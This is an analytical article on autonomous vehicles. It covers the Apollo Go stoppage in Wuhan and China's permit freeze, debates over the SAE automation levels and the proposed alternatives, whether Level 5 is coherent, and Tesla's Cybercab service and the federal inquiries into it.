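Baidu's Apollo Go is China's largest robotaxi service. By the company's figures for the second quarter of 2026, it covered 28 cities worldwide and had driven more than 350 million km in total, over 240 million of them without a driver. FintecDaily (2026), which reported these figures, put Apollo Go's Wuhan zone at 3,000 km², more than three times the size of Waymo's Bay Area zone. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, put the service's Chinese fleet at hundreds of vehicles in more than a dozen cities.

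Pony.ai said in April 2026 that it was operating in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen and preparing to enter Changsha and Hangzhou. WeRide also runs robotaxis in China. Both companies are listed in the United States, and neither had yet made a profit, according to The Straits Times.

These company statements are hard to compare because Baidu gave distances and Pony.ai gave only a list of cities. They also don't show how safe the fleets are. Baidu's driverless distance is more than half of Waymo's 271 million miles (436 million km), but calculating a crash rate also requires a crash count that outsiders can check.

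### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 cars stopped, some on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours.

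One passenger's car stopped just after turning a corner. A message on the screen instructed him to stay in his seat and said staff would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button, and an agent blamed a network fault and let him leave. Another passenger said the car cut off his emergency calls and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to ifeng (2026). Wuhan's police reported no injuries. The South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) mentioned rear-end collisions.

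Police blamed a system fault, and ifeng described it as a failure in Baidu's cloud service. An industry source told the Chinese news site The Paper that the cars had probably run a safety check and stopped on purpose. If so, they did what a Level 4 system should do when it cannot continue, but a car stopped on an elevated road at night is a hazard. Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of its investigation. By early September Baidu had still not explained the cause or what it had changed.

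The missing explanation matters for the operational design domain. Reports mentioned nothing unusual about the weather, roads or traffic that evening. If losing a server can stop every car in a city, the cars need the server connection to drive, and a regulator should see that condition in the written domain. ISO's taxonomy already includes connectivity.

Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. MIIT and two other agencies then called in officials from cities with robotaxi pilots and told them to review their operations, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The agencies also stopped new Level 4 permits nationwide, so no company could add robotaxis, start a test project or enter another city. Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services continued as normal.

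Regulators had frozen permits once before, for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs. In 2026 they froze permits again, this time because of a technical failure. A freeze slows every company equally and doesn't change the roads, speeds and weather covered by existing permits. California's order against Waymo, by contrast, barred one company from one kind of road.

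The review ended in late June, and some cities began issuing permits again in July. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Residents of Wuhan saw Apollo Go cars on the road that month, some with safety drivers. By 3 August customers could book them in the economic development zone and the districts of Caidian and Hanyang. FintecDaily reported that a user in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car.

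The reopened areas avoid the busy centre, which is sensible because a second stoppage would block fewer people. But a shutdown that starts in a company's servers would be just as likely in Caidian as downtown, so the smaller area limits disruption to Wuhan's traffic without showing whether Baidu has fixed the fault.

### Whether one city accepts another's evidence

Cities accept some evidence from elsewhere, but nearly always require local driving too. Pingshan's general rule for paid pilots requires either 30,000 km driven anywhere in China or 10,000 km driven in the district, so a local kilometre counts for as much as three driven elsewhere. Each car must still drive its proposed routes. For a car with an empty driver's seat, the first 15,000 km must all be driven in Pingshan.

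*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes several other arrangements for recognising outside tests and approvals. Yantai, a port in Shandong province, halves its local testing requirement to 120 hours or 500 km for low-speed delivery and shuttle vehicles that already have permission for commercial demonstrations elsewhere. Tianjin accepts a shorter application from companies with suitable evaluations from another city. Beijing and Shenzhen also have procedures for recognising tests done elsewhere.

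A fixed discount is easy to administer, but it ignores how similar the new place is to the old one. Pingshan gives the same credit for 30,000 km in neighbouring Guangzhou as for 30,000 km in Beijing, where winters are much colder. The Bayesian method for reusing evidence requires an estimate of how likely it is that the new place is no harder than the old one. Chongqing's law of November 2026 comes closer to this by requiring manufacturers to assess their systems on mountain roads, which have steep slopes, sharp bends, tunnels and fog. A good record on flat ground should therefore not be enough.

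Other cities gave Baidu's Apollo Go limited credit for the kilometres it had driven in Wuhan, but one evening's failure there stopped every company in the country from expanding. A general review was reasonable at first, because rivals' cars might have depended on their servers in the same way. Without a published cause, though, officials in Guangzhou cannot tell whether the cars on their streets have the fault that stopped Apollo Go's.

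The draft traffic law would shift more of the decision about where automated cars may drive to the national level. Once a car was registered, its automated system could operate wherever its design operating conditions were met, and the manufacturer would have to prevent it from switching on elsewhere. Read literally, this would mean Level 3 cars were no longer limited to lists of named roads, although robotaxi operators would presumably still need transport licences. The draft would also let authorities suspend or ban an automated system that poses a road safety risk, so they could respond to another incident like the one in Wuhan without freezing all permits.

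## Criticisms of the level system and the proposed alternatives

From 2027 China will apply one mandatory safety standard to Level 2 cars and another to cars at Levels 3 and 4, so a carmaker's choice of level will determine which standard its car must meet. SAE International created the levels for the narrower purpose of describing how a person and a system share the driving. Critics say that the level numbers look like a ranking and that manufacturers assign them to their own products. They also say that the levels do not indicate where a system works or how safe it is, and do little to keep a supervising driver attentive.

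### Numbers that look like a ranking

In 2020 two social scientists who had spent three years interviewing developers argued that a scale from 0 to 5 makes full automation look like the natural end point. They noted that people used "Level 4" both for Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and for slow shuttles on dedicated infrastructure at Heathrow Airport. They also thought the scale steers companies towards better sensors and computers and away from maps, connected vehicles and changes to the roads. London's Victoria line has run automatically since 1968 with very simple technology because its surroundings are tightly controlled. The researchers wanted a scheme without numbers that describes the conditions each vehicle needs.

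SAE International had already answered part of this criticism in J3016, which describes the levels as names for categories that imply no order of merit, sophistication or deployment. Driverless people movers on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs much more advanced technology.

This reply is right about merit, but the levels do have an order, because the system takes on more of the work as the number rises. SAE itself refers to a "step-wise progression through the levels" when listing its changes to an earlier German scheme. Readers also attach their own meanings to the numbers. Consumer Reports' *Levels of car automation* distinguishes Levels 4 and 5 only by whether a driver can take control, but the actual difference is the operational design domain. The longer descriptions in the September 2026 edition may prevent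 some of these mistakes.

### The maker chooses the level

SAE assigns levels by the maker's design intent. Critics call this a loophole because a company can label a system Level 2 and leave the customer responsible, no matter how much of the driving the system does.

Koopman argued in *(Obsolete article) Automation Levels for Vehicle Testing* (2021) that the levels concern what the maker intends, not how people operate the vehicle during testing, and that using them in regulations had put the public at risk. His main example was the beta test of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, in which customers supervised unfinished software on public roads.

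SAE classifies a test vehicle by the product its maker intends to build, so identical software can have different levels even when a person behind the wheel has to correct its errors in both cases. A company that sells the software to customers as driver assistance has a Level 2 system, while a company testing it for a future robotaxi has a Level 4 system. Some American state laws define an autonomous vehicle as one at roughly Level 3 or above, and under such a law only the robotaxi company would have to comply.

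Tesla tells customers to watch the road, so its supervised driving feature is Level 2 even on a trip where nobody touches the controls. Nelson Law's *I Can See Clearly Now that SAE J3016 is Gone* also calls the beta version "a true Level 2 system", although consumers sometimes mistook it for Level 3 or 4.

SAE defends assigning levels by the manufacturer's intent on the practical ground that no set of tests could conclusively identify a feature's level. There is also a safety argument. A system that makes one dangerous error every 10,000 km would seem faultless to most owners for months. If regulators reclassified it as Level 3 because of its good record, those owners could stop watching for an error that the system might not recognise. The Level 2 label makes clear that they must keep watching.

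Barbara Wendling, the chair of the J3016 committee, offered another defence in the interview that SAE International published in 2021. She said that a company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would risk serious liability, and that its competitors would probably call it out. This defence applies to companies that claim too high a level, but not to those that choose a low one to avoid responsibility, since competitors who do the same have no reason to complain.

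Companies do have that incentive, because a higher level can make them liable for crashes. Huang (2026) reports in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* that carmakers are turning to "Level 2+" systems that imitate Level 3 performance. The supplier Mobileye says it invented that term. Marketers have since added "L2++" and, in China, "L2.9", although J3016 rules out fractional levels. These labels suggest that the driver has almost nothing left to do, but the driver still has the same legal duty to supervise.

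Design intent is a good basis for telling drivers what they must do, but a poor one for deciding which laws a company must obey, because the company decides what that intent is.

### Domain and safety

A level on its own does not show whether a system can drive in a whole city or only in one car park. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) proposes describing each application by its domain, its level and its readiness, meaning how far development has progressed. It also reviews a proposal to divide Level 4 into five parts according to the road:

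- 4-A, a dedicated guideway
- 4-B, an expressway
- 4-C, a well-structured road
- 4-D, a road with limited structure
- 4-E, a disorganised area

The Eiheiji carts, which follow a buried wire along a path, would be close to 4-A, and a robotaxi in central San Francisco would have a later letter. This is more informative than calling both Level 4. But a letter for the road leaves out weather, speed and time of day, so two 4-B lorries could still differ in whether they may drive at night or in rain.

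SAE does not dispute the underlying point. J3016 treats the division of roles and the operating conditions as independent, and SAE International explains that it combined them into one scale for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 has to include both its level and its domain, a pair that SAE calls a "usage specification". People who quote the level alone are mostly at fault, but SAE made this easy by giving the level a short number and the domain no standard form. ISO 34503 later supplied a vocabulary for the domain, but the resulting description is a document, which is much harder to use in an advertisement than a number.

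SAE also deliberately leaves safety out of the levels, which is sensible. When a car goes on sale, its maker can state who has to watch the road, but nobody can know the crash rate until the cars have driven a long way, and each software update can change that rate.

### Keeping the driver attentive

The levels describe which tasks belong to the person but not whether people can do them. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) argues that this omission makes the levels a liability for design and regulation, citing decades of research into how people misuse and over-rely on automation. It also objects that J3016 has makers assign levels by intent and allows one car to offer features at several levels, because both rules give drivers more states to keep track of.

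If a car switches from a Level 3 feature to a Level 2 one as it leaves a traffic jam, the driver has to start watching the road, even though the car still steers and brakes and the seat and screen are the same. A driver who misses the change will behave as if the car were still at Level 3. Critics also doubt that people can take over on request at Level 3.

A fatal crash in China shows that a driver may not perform a duty even when J3016 assigns it clearly. In October 2025 a Changan Qiyuan A07 with its driver assistance switched on hit a broken-down lorry on an expressway in Jiangxi province, killing a family of three. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the system had failed to detect the lorry, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. At 100 km/h a car travels about 360 m in that time. Investigators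 named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the main causes.

SAE covers driver monitoring in separate documents. Wendling said in 2021 that every Level 2 system on the road had some form of it. She also acknowledged that owners had defeated Tesla's steering-wheel sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel, while General Motors' Super Cruise used a camera and switched off if the driver did not pay enough attention. Both systems were Level 2. Keeping a vocabulary separate from a design standard is reasonable, but a buyer who compares the two systems by level will miss a difference that could save their life.

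### The German and American schemes of 2013

SAE based its levels on those of BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. BASt had five categories, from "driver only" to "full automation". A system in the top category could detect its own limits and return to a minimal risk condition if the driver did not take over. BASt had no category for a car that could drive everywhere, so SAE added one as Level 5 and renamed the other levels to match.

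NHTSA also had five categories, numbered 0 to 4, and focused on who controlled the safety-critical functions. Its Level 4 covered every vehicle that could make a whole trip without supervision, whether its domain was limited or not. A robotaxi would be roughly at the top of either scheme. Neither solves the problems above, because both still rank cars by number and give little information about the domain.

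German researchers, including one who had led the writing of BASt's 2013 report, later helped develop a broader framework called the Principles of Operation. It separates functions that inform or warn the driver, functions that drive continuously, and functions that intervene briefly, such as automatic emergency braking. It therefore covers safety functions that the levels leave out. SAE cites the framework in J3016.

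### Mobileye's four categories

Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who run Mobileye, set out a scheme for buyers in *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). The scheme sorts products by whether the person must keep their eyes on the road, whether they must keep their hands on the wheel, whether there is a driver, and what the car must do when it cannot continue.

- **Eyes-on, hands-on.** The person drives and the system occasionally intervenes, for example with emergency braking.
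- **Eyes-on, hands-off.** The system steers and controls speed in a specified domain, and the person supervises. The car needs an effective way to check that they are paying attention.
- **Eyes-off, hands-off.** The system drives without supervision. If the domain ends and the person does not take over, the car must stop on the shoulder. A qualified driver stays in the seat to deal with problems at a standstill, such as a police officer directing traffic.
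- **No driver.** A remote operator deals with those problems.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz object most strongly to the division between Levels 3 and 4. J3016 lets a Level 3 system rely on a person for the fallback, and some of these systems stop in the lane if nobody responds, which they consider unsafe. Their eyes-off category includes only cars that can leave the traffic. They also set a minimum useful domain of freeways at up to 80 mph (129 km/h), including slip roads, so that a commuter does not have to keep taking over. They want the system to be capable of more than its customers can use. For example, a car that never changes lanes in normal driving should still be able to swerve when another car cuts in.

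Wendling's account of Level 3 contains the best defense of SAE's levels against Mobileye's scheme. A car may be able to pull over on most roads but not on a bridge without a shoulder. SAE classifies this car as Level 3 because it cannot guarantee a safe stop. Mobileye's scheme has no category for it unless the maker excludes such bridges from the operational design domain, which may be safer but makes the feature less useful. Mobileye's scheme therefore sets requirements for products, whereas J3016 describes existing ones.

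Mobileye also has a commercial interest in a separate category for eyes-on, hands-off systems, because it makes its own such system, SuperVision, look more distinctive. J3016 puts these systems in Level 2 along with basic ones that combine lane centring and adaptive cruise control. The distinction still has practical value, because hands-free driving is legal in the United States and prohibited in mainland China, according to S&P Global.

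Mobileye still uses SAE's level numbers. Its *Level 3 autonomy explained* uses "Level three" for eyes-off driving, and Shashua called the SAE taxonomy "good for engineers" in Mobileye's *Hands off eyes off taxonomy for automated driving* (2023).

### Koopman's modes and Newly Possible's trips

Koopman (2021) proposed four modes that describe the person's job. In assistive mode, the person drives with some help. In supervised mode, the car steers and controls its speed while the person watches the road. In automated mode, the person may look away, and in autonomous mode, the car needs no human driver. Koopman meant the modes to complement the levels in public discussion, while engineers would keep using SAE's terms. PAVE's *A User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, from a public education campaign, presents the same proposal.

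These modes are easier to understand than the levels, but they do not close the loophole by themselves, because someone still has to decide whether a car belongs in supervised or automated mode. Koopman's later work with Widen on liability comes closer to closing it because it has a separate mode for testing, which would apply to a person supervising a prototype whatever product the maker planned to sell.

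Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* classifies trips instead. You may have to drive for the whole trip, only when prompted to keep the trip safe, or only when prompted to reach your destination. On other trips you never have to drive, though some of them let you drive if you want. Under these definitions, anyone who has to pay attention is driving. The categories separate Level 3 from a Level 4 motorway feature more clearly than the level numbers do, because ignoring a prompt from the Level 4 feature delays the trip but doesn't make it unsafe.

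### Three products under four schemes

The table applies the schemes to Tesla's supervised feature, the existing German version of Drive Pilot, and Waymo's driverless service.

| Product | J3016 | Mobileye | Koopman's modes | Newly Possible's trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's supervised driving feature | Level 2 | Eyes-on, hands-off | Supervised | You must drive for the whole trip |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Level 3 | Eyes-off, but only if it can always stop off the road | Automated | You must drive if prompted, to keep the trip safe |
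| Waymo robotaxi | Level 4 | No driver | Autonomous | You never need to drive, and may not |

All four schemes make the person in the Tesla responsible for watching the road, and none would make the company the driver. Mobileye's would also require Tesla to monitor the driver effectively. Newly Possible's puts the trip in the same group as one in a car with no automation, which is accurate about the driver's duty, but Tesla would not want to advertise the car that way.

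The choice of scheme matters most for Drive Pilot. Under J3016, the user must perform the fallback when asked. If a law adopted Mobileye's eyes-off category, Mercedes-Benz would have to ensure that the car could always reach the shoulder, and the user would no longer be needed to prevent a crash. Drive Pilot's current top speed of 95 km/h would also be below Mobileye's minimum. The law would be stricter for makers and easier on users, and users could no longer look away in a car that did not meet these conditions.

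The SAE and Mobileye schemes agree about Waymo as long as its remote staff only give advice. Wendling said that a robotaxi would be Level 3 if a remote worker steered it around a double-parked van, but Level 4 if it carried out the manoeuvre itself on instructions. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz let a remote operator resolve such problems without drawing this distinction, so they would presumably classify both cars as "no driver". If a law gave duties to the fallback-ready user of a Level 3 system, the remote worker who steered the car would have those duties under SAE's scheme but might not under Mobileye's.

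### New standards in 2025 and 2026

None of the alternatives has displaced the levels. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) noted that the SAE levels had been criticized as ambiguous, often misused, and poor at describing real products, but that no other scheme was as widely accepted. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) judged the levels a solid basis that should be improved rather than abandoned.

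SAE International has taken that course. Its April 2025 standard for heavy vehicles, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems*, also assigns levels to whichever feature is engaged. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), which covers vehicles that share information or coordinate with each other, uses J3016's definition of the driving task.

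China has made a more substantial change by dividing Level 2. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) describes a standard, effective 1 January 2027, that sets requirements for three types of system: basic single-lane, basic multi-lane, and navigation-assisted, which follows a route. The standard also covers data recording, instructions and training for users. About 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have Level 2 assistance, and more than 30% have the navigation-assisted kind.

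This standard doesn't change who the driver is, but a maker can no longer avoid specific safety requirements by labeling its most capable system Level 2. Those requirements depend partly on what the system does. The label will still affect liability. City News Service reports that carmakers will bear some legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4, and that they have often avoided blame at Level 2 by arguing that the driver failed to pay attention.

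### SAE's defence and the use of levels in law

Wendling defended J3016 as a convention that could have been different but is comprehensive and consistent. She called it an engineering standard, "not really aimed at the general public", and said that people could not have these arguments without it. J3016 also imposes no requirements, so SAE can fairly say that it never asked anyone to base a driver's duties on a manufacturer's declaration.

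The claim that J3016 is meant for engineers is harder to accept, because SAE's list of purposes in the 2021 edition includes answering questions of scope for laws, policies and regulations. One of the edition's guiding principles was to be useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse". Lawmakers who adopted the levels used them roughly as SAE suggested. The US Department of Transportation put them in its automated vehicles policy, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, and China's standard for automated driving applies to Levels 3 and 4 by name.

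The defence holds for the definitions. A law needs some way to separate cars that require a supervisor from cars that don't, and SAE's line between Levels 2 and 3 is clear. But a law should not borrow the rule that the maker decides which side of the line its car is on.

Regulators will test systems under the Chinese standard for Levels 3 and 4, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, so a company cannot simply declare that its customers may look away. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act doesn't use the levels and has officials decide whether a feature can drive safely without anyone monitoring it.

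Neither approach forces a company to seek approval. A British carmaker could build a system that drives nearly perfectly, never apply for authorisation, and sell it as driver assistance. The customer would remain the driver. From January 2027, marketing rules will stop the company from calling that system "self-driving", but the customer may still trust it as if it were.

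## Whether Level 5 is a coherent goal

Level 5 is the only level of automated driving without an operational design domain. SAE International and ISO describe this differently. Engineers could in principle build a vehicle that meets SAE's description, but no vehicle could meet ISO's if it is read literally.

### Two definitions

SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines a Level 5 system as one that can drive anywhere "within its region of the world", in all road conditions in which a "typically skilled human driver" could reasonably drive an ordinary car. Its maker sets no limits on weather, time of day or place. But the car may pull over and wait for conditions to improve when people could not drive either, and SAE's examples are a white-out snowstorm, flooded roads and glare ice. The definition covers only roads open to the public, including car parks, so a Level 5 car doesn't have to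 drive off-road.

ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), the ISO 34503 standard for specifying operational design domains, calls the Level 5 domain "unlimited" in its scope note and adds that "operation is possible everywhere".

SAE requires a Level 5 system to drive in all conditions in which a typically skilled person can reasonably drive, while ISO's note requires it to drive in every condition there is. No vehicle can meet ISO's requirement. For example, if freezing rain reduces the tyres' coefficient of friction to 0.05, they can push against the road with a force of at most about 5% of the car's weight. The car will then slide down any slope steeper than 5%, however well it is driven.

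ISO probably didn't mean the note literally. It explains why a standard for listing limits applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4, and ISO also publishes SAE's definitions in PAS 22736. But a buyer or legislator who reads the note literally would expect a car that never has to stop for the weather.

SAE's table of roles lists two triggers for a Level 5 fallback, a system failure and a user's request. It omits weather too bad for people to drive in, although the notes to the definition require the car to stop in such weather. A Level 5 car therefore has a boundary, at the limit of the conditions people can drive in. It has to detect when it is about to cross that boundary, and it could miss a sheet of ice just as a Level 4 car can.

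### Whose skill is typical

There is no agreed test of what a typically skilled driver can manage. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces older SAE wording that covered all conditions "that can be managed by a human driver", and *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an American carmakers' association, uses similar wording. Read strictly, this would include driving on a frozen lake if a rally driver could manage it. The 2021 SAE edition excludes such cases by adding "typically skilled" and "reasonably", but it doesn't specify whose skill counts.

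In a hypothetical case, 90% of drivers in Fairbanks, Alaska, and 10% of drivers in Miami could cope with packed snow. If "typically skilled" means that at least half of local drivers could cope, a Level 5 car must drive on packed snow in Fairbanks but may stop in Miami, although its software is the same in both cities. If the region is the whole United States, the requirement depends on the share of all US drivers who could cope.

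The definition of Level 5, like those of the other levels, doesn't cover how well the car drives, so a car that crashed on packed snow five times as often as local drivers could still be Level 5.

This vagueness does not make the definition incoherent. Courts apply standards just as vague, such as the care expected of a reasonable driver. But a court judges one driver in one situation afterward, while a company that claims Level 5 has to apply the definition in advance to every road in a region.

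### The case against Level 5 as a goal

A maker cannot prove by trials alone that a feature is Level 5. Any level is hard to verify by testing, and Level 5 is the hardest because testers have no list of conditions to work through. A single failure doesn't disprove the claim either, since SAE says that a feature designed as Level 5 would not automatically drop to Level 4 because it met a road it could not handle. That is sensible for one odd road, but SAE does not say how many such roads would change the feature's level.

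Laws and customs also differ from place to place. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, a rule that British drivers never learn. Waymo has operated in American cities for years, and its cars can still get it wrong. Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

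SAE relaxes its definition of Level 5 to deal with borders, conceding that the requirement to drive wherever a typical person can might be impossible to meet literally. A car that can drive on all American roads may therefore count as Level 5 even if legal or business reasons keep it out of Canada and Mexico, although a typically skilled American can drive to Toronto without much trouble.

Level 5 may also add little to a capable Level 4 car. Suppose someone makes 1,000 car trips a year and owns a Level 4 car that can complete 99% of them. If the car has a steering wheel and its owner has a licence, the owner can drive the other ten. The conditions that the car can't handle on those ten trips are probably the most expensive to add, because each is rare and needs its own evidence. Mobileye's alternative to the levels has no category for a car that can go everywhere.

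### The case for it

SAE defends the distinction between Levels 4 and 5 on the grounds that, for people who cannot drive, only a Level 5 vehicle could meet all the needs that an ordinary car meets for everyone else. The trips that a Level 4 vehicle cannot make matter much more to a blind person than to someone with a licence, and they may fall on the same icy days when taxis are scarce.

Human drivers also generalise to new places. Someone who passes a driving test in Ohio can hire a car in Arizona the next day and manage unfamiliar junctions, signs and dust. A system that generalised like this would not need its maker to add cities one at a time or foresee every combination of conditions. Waymo claims a version of this ability for its own software, though it has published no test in a city excluded from the training data.

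Private ownership is another reason to want a domain close to H. A robotaxi company can keep its fleet where the cars work, but a private owner wants the car to go wherever the owner is going. If the car has no controls, nobody aboard can drive it outside its domain.

### Tesla's claims and its services

Tesla is the best test of these arguments because its chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised general autonomy for years. According to The Robot Report, he once claimed that Tesla would reach Level 5, and the company had to backtrack.

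In November 2026 Tesla invited selected customers to buy the Cybercab, a two-seat car that normally has no steering wheel or pedals. Musk said the offer would become available nationwide as regulators approved it, according to The Indian Express' *Tesla invites select customers to buy Cybercab for personal use*. This suggests that the remaining limits are legal rather than technical. Under J3016, a Level 5 vehicle can have legal limits but not technical ones.

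Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised Model Ys, according to UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles*. It reached Dallas and Houston in April 2026 and Miami in July. The Cybercab began commercial rides in Austin on 3 September and in Dallas in November, with Miami due on 12 December. A tracking site that relies on users and public sources lists more than 1,300 cars in the fleet.

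Several of the limits on these cars do not seem to come from the law. Potter writes in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that Texas and Florida restrict automated vehicles less than other states do, but that a private Cybercab will drive itself only in parts of those two states.

The driverless service also avoids highways, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Texas law can't be the reason, since Aurora's lorries use the state's interstates without drivers. Tesla does test Cybercabs on highways, but those cars have steering wheels and people driving or supervising. One of them crashed on an Austin highway in September. In Austin, then, Tesla let the system drive alone on slow streets but used a human driver on faster roads.

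Motori Magazine's *Tesla Cybercab in vendita* reports that Tesla also restricted night service because the system had trouble recognising low-contrast obstacles. The company extended the hours to 11 pm, then midnight, then 2 am, and the service now runs around the clock. The magazine calls the Cybercab a Level 4 car, and these extensions are an example of how a Level 4 operator widens its domain.

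Much less is public about bad weather. NHTSA asked Tesla in 2025 how its robotaxis would cope with it, and Tesla said its answers were confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025). In March 2026 Newsday reported that the agency was examining nine crashes of Tesla's supervised system in fog and other poor conditions. The cameras had missed hazards, and the software had been slow to alert the driver.

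Those cars had human drivers, so the crashes don't show how a robotaxi behaves in fog. But Tesla relies on cameras alone, as WardsAuto notes. People often manage fog by slowing down, and a Level 5 car would have to do the same. If a Tesla pulls over in fog while ordinary traffic continues, it is behaving like a Level 4 car that has reached the limit of its domain.

### Tesla's safety record and the federal inquiries

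Tesla says its robotaxis have covered more than 10 million autonomous miles, but it has not separated supervised from unsupervised miles in that total. According to its 21 October safety report, as summarised by AutoGuide, the cars drove 3.11 million miles without a safety monitor between January and mid-October and injured nobody.

By the rule of 3/n, Tesla's record of no injuries in 3.11 million miles shows with 95% confidence that its injury rate is below about 1 per million miles. The record is weak evidence about serious injuries, because human drivers in Waymo's cities have only about one serious-injury crash every 4.7 million miles. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have roughly an even chance of having no such crashes in 3.11 million miles, and Tesla's use of slow streets makes that outcome even more likely.

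NHTSA's file of driverless crashes had 43 Tesla reports by the autumn. The median speed just before the crash was 1 mph, and the highest was 29 mph (47 km/h), according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. Four of the crashes involved Cybercabs. In two of those, another vehicle hit a stationary Cybercab. In the third, a Cybercab drove into a water-filled pothole in a car park, and in the fourth, one crossed a raised concrete edge and a pavement before dropping off a kerb. Nobody was hurt. SAE counts public car parks as roads, and a typically skilled driver can usually leave one without driving off the tarmac.

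Federal officials are looking at narrower questions than whether the cars could drive anywhere. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit on 3 September, the day commercial rides began. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the agency wants to know how far Tesla certified the Cybercab by deciding that some standards do not apply to a car without pedals or mirrors. Amazon's Zoox instead obtained a federal exemption in July. The audit concerns the vehicle's equipment, so even a result in Tesla's favour would not show whether the car can drive in snow.

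The other inquiry bears more directly on driving. On 9 October NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency has yet to decide whether to investigate further. If the allegation is true, the cars are breaking a rule that depends on place and time of day, inside an operating area that Tesla chose.

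### Owning a car with a boundary

The Cybercab's sale terms weaken the argument that a private car without controls needs Level 5. Buyers pay $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 monthly subscription, and Tesla's email told them that the car was "Only available in supported service areas". TechRadar's *You can now buy your own Tesla Cybercab* notes that most cities are outside those areas, and Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, writes that owners may have little control over how they use the car.

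So a company can offer a private car with a narrow domain if the buyer accepts something closer to a personal taxi. An owner who moved to Ohio could not use the car there. Tesla also plans a family version of the Model Y without controls, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*, and a family car is more likely to leave town. Deliveries of the Cybercab were due to begin in Austin in December, so it is too early to know how much the boundary will bother people.

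Tesla could reply that it limits the cars out of caution, and that the software could already drive elsewhere. J3016 gives no clear way to classify a capable car kept in Austin, because the company could cite either of two passages. One lets a car remain Level 5 when business reasons keep it out of a country. The other, a footnote, gives revenue and risk management as possible reasons for a limited operational design domain.

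### A very wide Level 4

Level 4 and Level 5 systems do the same job, and neither the German nor the NHTSA scheme of 2013 had a separate category for unlimited driving. If a maker added conditions to a Level 4 domain until it contained all of H, the system could do everything SAE requires of Level 5, so the two levels differ in capability only by degree.

The maker's promise does differ, most of all for conditions that nobody thought of. Under the restrictive convention, anything missing from a Level 4 specification is outside the domain. At Level 5, a missing condition is inside the domain if an ordinary driver could manage it. When a Waymo drove over a lit firework in July, the company could have argued that burning objects were never part of its domain. A Level 5 maker would have no such defence, because most people would stop or steer round the firework. Adding conditions to a Level 4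 specification never creates this obligation to handle unlisted ones.

### Evidence for a Level 5 claim

An assessor could avoid defining a typical driver by testing the claim on a random sample of trips that people actually made across a region, in the same weather. The drivers had judged these trips manageable, though some were wrong. If the vehicle completed 3,000 such trips without a failure, the rule of 3/n would still allow up to 100,000 failures a day in a country with 100 million daily car trips. Lowering that limit to 100 a day would take 3 million trips without a failure.

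Engineers can also estimate how much remains unseen with the Good–Turing method, which uses the number of kinds of event observed exactly once. Suppose they sort a million trips by the oddest situation in each and find 40 kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next trip brings a kind they have never seen is then about 40 in a million, or about four such trips a day for a fleet making 100,000 trips a day. The estimate holds only for the places where the fleet already drives, and it depends on how finely the engineers sort the situations. The system may also handle a new kind of situation correctly.

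The easiest evidence to collect may be a record of where the car stops or refuses a trip because of the conditions. For each case, reviewers could check whether ordinary traffic kept moving through the same place at the same time. A car that stops only where nearly everyone else has stopped is behaving as SAE's definition requires. Reviewers would need to treat flooded roads separately, because some drivers go through water they should have avoided.
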